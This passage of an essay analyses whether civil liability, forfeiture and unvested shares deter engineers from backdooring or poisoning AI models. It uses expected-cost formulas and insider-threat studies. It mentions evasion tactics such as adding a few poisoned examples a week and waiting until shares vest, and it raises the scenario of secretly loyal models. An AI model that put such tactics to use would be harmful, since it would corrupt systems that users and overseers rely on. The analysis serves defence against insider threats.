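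A court order against the engineer also could not reach most of the copies, because it would not bind an innocent customer who runs the model on his own computers. The company can send such customers a corrected version and, if its contracts allow, require them to install it. If the company released the weights publicly, it can publish a warning, but strangers may keep using and adapting the altered copy for years.

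## Whether the threat of civil liability deters

A court can rarely repair a tampered model, and it may take years to award the company any money. Civil remedies would be worth much more if the threat of them stopped engineers from tampering in the first place, which is how New York's courts justify forfeiture. For the threat to work on a particular engineer, five things have to be true before she touches the model:

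1. She knows that tampering could cost her pay and shares.
2. She expects the company to catch her.
3. She expects the company to sue her and win.
4. She has wealth that the company can reach.
5. She values that wealth more than what tampering would bring her.

Each of these is probably true of many engineers, but the threat has little effect on someone for whom even one is false, however large the penalty.

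### The expected cost of tampering

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of suffering it. For a person who is indifferent to risk, a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 deters as much as the certain loss of $10,000. Steven Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this has a limit, because people can't pay more than they have, so liability beyond a person's wealth adds no deterrence.

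For an engineer, the two ideas combine into a short formula:

expected cost = (1 − q) × p × min(S, W)

S is the sanction, W is the wealth the company can reach, and min(S, W) is the smaller of the two. The variable q is the chance that the engineer's plan succeeds and puts her beyond enforcement, for instance because she moves to a country that ignores American judgments. If that doesn't happen, p is the chance that the company catches her and holds her liable.

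Suppose the hypothetical engineer works in New York, has no chance of escaping (q = 0), and owns enough to pay whatever a court orders. She could forfeit $1.6 million in pay and vested shares and lose $2.4 million in unvested shares, so S is $4 million. At p = 20%, her expected cost is $800,000, so she could still expect to gain by taking a $2 million bribe from a rival. The chance of liability would have to reach 50% for the expected cost to match the bribe.

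That calculation somewhat understates what she could lose, because a court would also make her hand over the bribe. If the company could find all of it, she would stand to lose $6 million, and p would need to reach only 33%. But a careful briber would put the money where the company couldn't find it.

| Situation | Most she can lose | Expected cost at p = 20% | p needed to match a $2 million bribe |
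|---|---|---|---|
| New York, q = 0 | $4 million | $800,000 | 50% |
| The company also recovers the bribe | $6 million | $1.2 million | 33% |
| San Francisco, if she keeps her salary and vested shares | $2.4 million | $480,000 | 83% |
| New York, with only $600,000 in reach besides her unvested shares | $3 million | $600,000 | 67% |
| New York, with $600,000 in reach and no unvested shares | $600,000 | $120,000 | Impossible |
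| New York, q = 25% | $4 million | $600,000 | 67% |
| New York, q = 50% | $4 million | $400,000 | 100% |

Above q = 50%, even certain liability whenever she fails to escape would not outweigh the bribe.

The formula leaves out several things that affect the decision to take a bribe. Most people dislike risk and would want much more than $800,000 to accept a one-in-five chance of losing $4 million. An engineer also risks her career, her friendships at work and possibly prison. But a judgment may come years after the bribe, and people tend to give distant losses less weight than immediate gains.

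### Whether she knows the rule and thinks about it

Few engineers have heard of the faithless-servant doctrine, so its penalty can't deter most of them. Even a specialist lawyer couldn't say exactly how much the hypothetical engineer would lose in San Francisco.

An engineer doesn't need to know the doctrine to be deterred, though. She can presumably guess that secretly damaging her employer's product would get her dismissed, and she can look up what her unvested shares are worth. A company can tell her the rest by having her sign a promise not to tamper, which states what she would forfeit if she broke it.

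People who know the rule but give it no thought are harder to deter. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), by researchers from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to sabotage an American organisation or harm someone through its computer systems. It found that 62% of the saboteurs had planned the act in advance, yet 85% had not considered how severe the consequences could be. One graphic artist, who had built his company's website, defaced it the same day he learned that the company was about to suspend him.

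The 85% figure is somewhat uncertain because it describes what the saboteurs were thinking, but the evidence came mostly from case files and interviews with investigators and employers, and only one saboteur was interviewed. Everyone in the sample had also committed sabotage, so the study can't show how many other angry employees thought about the consequences and were deterred.

### The chance of being caught

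*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Real offenders therefore don't seem to follow Becker's formula, in which doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of suffering it. Most of the research concerns police and prisons, so it may not fully apply to highly paid engineers who could lose their shares. But it suggests that an AI company would deter more tampering by detecting it reliably than by threatening a larger forfeiture.

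About three-quarters of the saboteurs in the Secret Service and CERT study tried to hide their identity or their actions, but investigators identified them anyway, with the help of system logs in 70% of cases. Somebody noticed an irregularity in the information or the system in 63% of cases, and the system failed in 42% (some cases involved both). The people who noticed were mostly customers, supervisors and other staff outside the security team.

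Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, was unimpressed that most of these attackers were caught, because the researchers could only study attacks that someone had noticed. He worried more about insiders whose attacks are less obvious. His objection applies strongly to model tampering. An engineer who makes training jobs crash creates the kind of irregularity that exposed the saboteurs in the study, but a backdoor creates none until someone uses the trigger.

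The logs used to identify those saboteurs would also be less useful against her. Only 43% of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they struck, and the logs were most often records of remote connections. Such records can help expose a dismissed administrator who connects at night, but they are much less useful against an engineer who edits training data at her desk as part of her job.

Other research on insiders supports this conclusion. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that the best insiders may never be found and that organisations underestimate the problem because they "mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence". CRE's *Insider Threat Study* reprints the conclusions of a report on fraud in American financial firms, which found that criminals who went "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. An engineer could do the same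 by adding a few poisoned examples a week instead of a thousand in one day.

The best reason for an engineer who tampers with a model to worry is that she can't know what the company will be able to detect later. If the company keeps its old models and datasets, a test invented in the next several years could reveal what she did. Her chance of being discovered could therefore be much higher than it would be with today's tests alone. How much this deters her depends on whether she thinks that far ahead and whether the deadline for suing her will have passed by then.

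An engineer's belief about the chance of detection matters more than the chance itself, so a company has a reason to tell its engineers that it checks for tampering. It has an equally good reason not to tell them how. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies describe their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published description could give a malicious employee a roadmap. A company might reasonably announce that it plants test changes to see whether reviewers find them, and publish the detection rate if it is high, without saying which datasets it watches most closely.

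### Why companies keep quiet

Even an engineer who expects to be caught may doubt that anyone will sue her. In the Secret Service and CERT study, 96% of the incidents were reported to law enforcement and only 4% led to a civil lawsuit. The 96% figure overstates how common such reports are, because the study's cases came from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, where quiet dismissals rarely appear.

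In CSO's *2010 CyberSecurity Watch Survey* (2010), which had 523 respondents, organisations handled an average of 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. CERT's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017) summarises a later survey of about 400 organisations, which still tended to deal with insiders in-house. Nearly a third could not identify the person behind an incident, and a quarter lacked enough information to take legal action.

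Lawsuits are more common in fraud cases, but still the exception. Security Magazine's *Fewer Organizations Referring Fraud to Law Enforcement* (2018) describes a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,690 workplace frauds. About 23% led to a civil suit, and employers reported 58% to law enforcement, down from 69% ten years earlier. Professional examiners had investigated these cases, so the employers had usually taken them seriously already.

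The employers who didn't go to the police gave reasons that apply to lawsuits too. Security Magazine reports that 38% feared bad publicity, 33% thought internal discipline was enough, and 24% worried about the cost. Cost would presumably deter even more of them from suing, since employers have to pay their own lawyers in a civil case.

An AI company has further reasons to stay silent. If its complaint describes a backdoor, customers can learn that the product was unsafe, and some may sue. The engineer's lawyers can demand records of how the company trains and secures its models. Others could also learn from a detailed public account how to plant a similar backdoor. And if the engineer has little money left, the company may take these risks and never collect the judgment.

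In one of the sabotage cases, a city government passed over an employee for promotion to finance director, and he deleted files from his own and a colleague's computers the day before the new director started. City officials and the lead detective disagreed about whether all the files had been recovered. He faced no criminal charges, and the city let him resign.

Employees can be punished even when no case reaches court. A company that handles an incident internally may still dismiss the employee, and an engineer who is shown a draft complaint may give up her shares before anyone files it. The 72% figure therefore overstates how often insiders go unpunished.

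However, private outcomes do little to deter other engineers, who don't hear about them. The company that sues bears all the bad publicity, while its competitors share the benefit if engineers everywhere become more cautious. Each company therefore has a reason to sue less often than would be best for all of them. Arbitration reduces the bad publicity, but it also keeps other engineers from learning about the case. ByteDance sued its intern only after the sabotage had become public, when it had less to gain from silence.

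Reporting laws may eventually reduce the secrecy. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and only one day if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt. A quiet loss of coding ability probably wouldn't count. Reporting an incident to the state also doesn't oblige the company to sue anyone, though it removes some of the advantage of hiding the incident.

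### Unvested shares as a bond

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a way to punish misconduct without a lawsuit. They suggested paying police officers and inspectors, who might take bribes, more than they could earn elsewhere and holding part of it back as a kind of bond for good behaviour, for instance as a pension. Anyone dismissed for misconduct would then lose something valuable.

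Unvested shares give an AI engineer something to lose, whether or not her employer designed them for that purpose. The hypothetical engineer would lose $2.4 million if the company dismissed her, and few rank-and-file employees in any industry have so much at stake. Most of the saboteurs in the Secret Service and CERT study were administrators, programmers and other technical staff of the late 1990s, who presumably had far less to lose. Their indifference to the consequences may therefore not predict how she would act.

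But the bond shrinks as the shares vest. With a year left on her grant, she has $1.2 million at stake, and with a month left she has $100,000. An engineer who plans ahead can wait until then to tamper with a model. The company can prevent this by giving her new shares before the old ones finish vesting, as many employers already do to keep people from leaving.

A competitor can also undo the bond by replacing whatever shares a dismissed engineer loses. Becker and Stigler's scheme depends on paying someone more than she could get elsewhere, and other AI companies may be willing to match her pay. They would hesitate if they knew why she had been dismissed, but they may never find out if her old employer keeps quiet, which weakens both dismissal and the threat of a lawsuit as deterrents.

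Shavell's limit applies to any liability beyond the shares. A contract that exposes the engineer to a $50 million judgment deters her no more than one that exposes her to a judgment for everything she owns, and bankruptcy might let her keep some of that. Courts also don't always award the full loss. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) describes an insider who stole trading data from a financial firm and caused more than $1 million in damage, but the firm was awarded only $750,000 in restitution.

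### Money, grievance, ideology and power

The formula best describes an engineer who wants money, because she compares sums and the company can threaten her with a larger loss than she could gain. Yet Banerjee and Aarne don't consider financially motivated groups a leading threat. They discuss one scheme in which an attacker makes a model too optimistic about certain shares, buys them, and profits when investors follow the model's advice. They think it would rarely be worth the trouble, because the attacker can't predict how traders will use the advice, has to time the purchases correctly, and may attract regulators' attention. Civil liability may therefore be most effective against a fairly rare kind of tamperer.

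A bribe is a simpler way to make tampering pay, because the engineer doesn't have to profit from the altered model herself. The threat of liability raises the bribe she will demand. If her expected cost is $800,000, she will want at least that much. This might be too expensive for a small competitor that hopes to win a few customers. A foreign government that wants a backdoor in widely used software could easily pay it, and could also offer to get her out of the country, which raises q.

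Grievance was by far the most common motive in the Secret Service and CERT study. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases, and a specific event triggered 92% of them, usually a dismissal, a dispute with the employer, or a demotion or transfer. The study excluded cases where the main aim was money or theft, so these figures describe saboteurs rather than insiders in general. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) report that CERT's follow-up work covered 54 sabotage cases from a collection of 150 insider crimes.

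The bond works badly against an angry engineer because dismissal takes away her unvested shares just when she has most reason to want revenge. After that, the company has nothing left to withhold. In the study, 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation they attacked. This is a good reason to end an engineer's access before telling her she has lost her job.

Threats can also make resentment worse. Osterritter argues that monitoring and punishment alone may worsen misconduct by insiders, while fair treatment, recognition and supportive managers reduce it. He lists summary dismissal among the responses that can push a troubled employee towards a harmful act. In the Secret Service and CERT study, 80% of the saboteurs had behaved in ways that worried someone beforehand, and in 31% of cases someone else, usually a colleague, knew something of the plan. A manager who listened to the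 complaint, or a colleague who felt able to report the plan, might have prevented some of these attacks more easily than any penalty could.

Ideology also weakens the threat. An engineer who believes that a model could kill thousands of people will be willing to lose $4 million to cripple it. She may even welcome a lawsuit, since it would give her a public hearing. But most people with strong convictions also need money, so the threat may still affect how they act. If an engineer can refuse the work or report the danger without losing her shares, but would lose everything by corrupting the data, she has a good reason to refuse or report instead. The threat deters her best when she has a lawful alternative that she thinks might work.

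No complaint procedure would satisfy a recruit who spies out of loyalty to another country. Martin and Mercer consider insiders directed by a capable outside organisation the most dangerous, though they say most known insiders turned against their employers only after joining.

Civil liability would hardly deter an engineer who wants power. Suppose she thinks a secretly loyal model has a 1% chance of giving her control over something she values at $1 billion. That chance is worth $10 million to her. Even if the company always caught her in the other 99% of cases and took the full $4 million, her expected cost would be only $3.96 million. If she succeeded, she might also control the people who decide whether to sue.

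A junior engineer probably could not get that far alone. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about executives in this respect, because a sudden jump in what models can do may tempt executives to make a system loyal to themselves. An executive could have a much higher q than an engineer, and more influence over whether anyone investigates.

### Liability, dismissal, prosecution and technical checks

Banerjee and Aarne judge that legal consequences, including both prosecution and civil liability, provide "some deterrence". They weigh this against the access and knowledge that make an employee's attack more likely to succeed. When they summarize what each kind of attacker risks, they list only criminal prosecution for insiders. Leaving out civil suits seems fair, since a suit adds little to what many insiders risk, but the summary also leaves out dismissal.

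In a rough calculation, dismissal accounts for almost nine-tenths of the engineer's expected loss. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of discovering the tampering and a 70% chance of then identifying the engineer. If it dismisses her whenever it identifies her, her chance of dismissal is 35% and her expected loss of unvested shares is $840,000. Suppose it also sues in 23% of those cases, the rate in the fraud study, and wins 80% of the suits. The chance of a judgment is then about 6.4%, and the expected forfeiture of pay is about $103,000. The inputs are guesses or come from studies of other misconduct, but the lawsuit would still account for the smaller part of the loss unless the company sued much more often.

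Dismissal requires too little proof, which is the opposite of a lawsuit's weakness. An engineer has less to gain from staying honest if she thinks the company might dismiss her on suspicion alone. The threat of dismissal deters her only if she believes that honest people generally keep their jobs.

The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose in a civil suit, which is the limit Shavell identified. Prosecutors charged 90% of the saboteurs in the Secret Service and CERT study, and most of those charged were convicted. About 42% of those convicted went to prison, for 12 months on average and 41 months at most. But a prosecutor has to prove more than an employer does, and the criminal statutes may not cover an engineer who had permission to open the files. The threat of a civil suit is therefore useful alongside the threat of prosecution, because the company can still sue when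 prosecutors decline to bring charges.

Technical checks can stop an engineer whom the threat of liability would not deter. Delaney and colleagues divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. Liability can only change an engineer's motive, while access limits and a second person's approval reduce her opportunity, whether she is greedy, angry, idealistic or working for a foreign government. Keeney and colleagues recommended two-person control over critical changes after finding that 61% of the saboteurs they studied had used only simple methods, such as ordinary user commands. A careless reviewer can still approve a harmful change, and two colleagues can conspire.

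Good records also make the threat of liability a stronger deterrent. If better logs raise the chance of liability from 20% to 50%, the New York engineer's expected cost rises from $800,000 to $2 million, which matches the bribe. At a 20% chance, a court would have to take $10 million from her to have the same effect, and she doesn't have that much. A company that wants to deter tampering should therefore probably spend more on logging and testing before it asks its lawyers for a harsher contract.

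How a company monitors its employees also matters. CSO found that 32% of organisations watched the online activity of employees who had resigned or might be disgruntled. This is understandable because many saboteurs had a grievance, but an engineer who learns that the company began watching her after she complained has a new grievance, and her colleagues learn not to complain. Recording every change to the training data, whoever makes it, avoids singling her out. It also covers the executives whom a list of disgruntled employees would probably omit.
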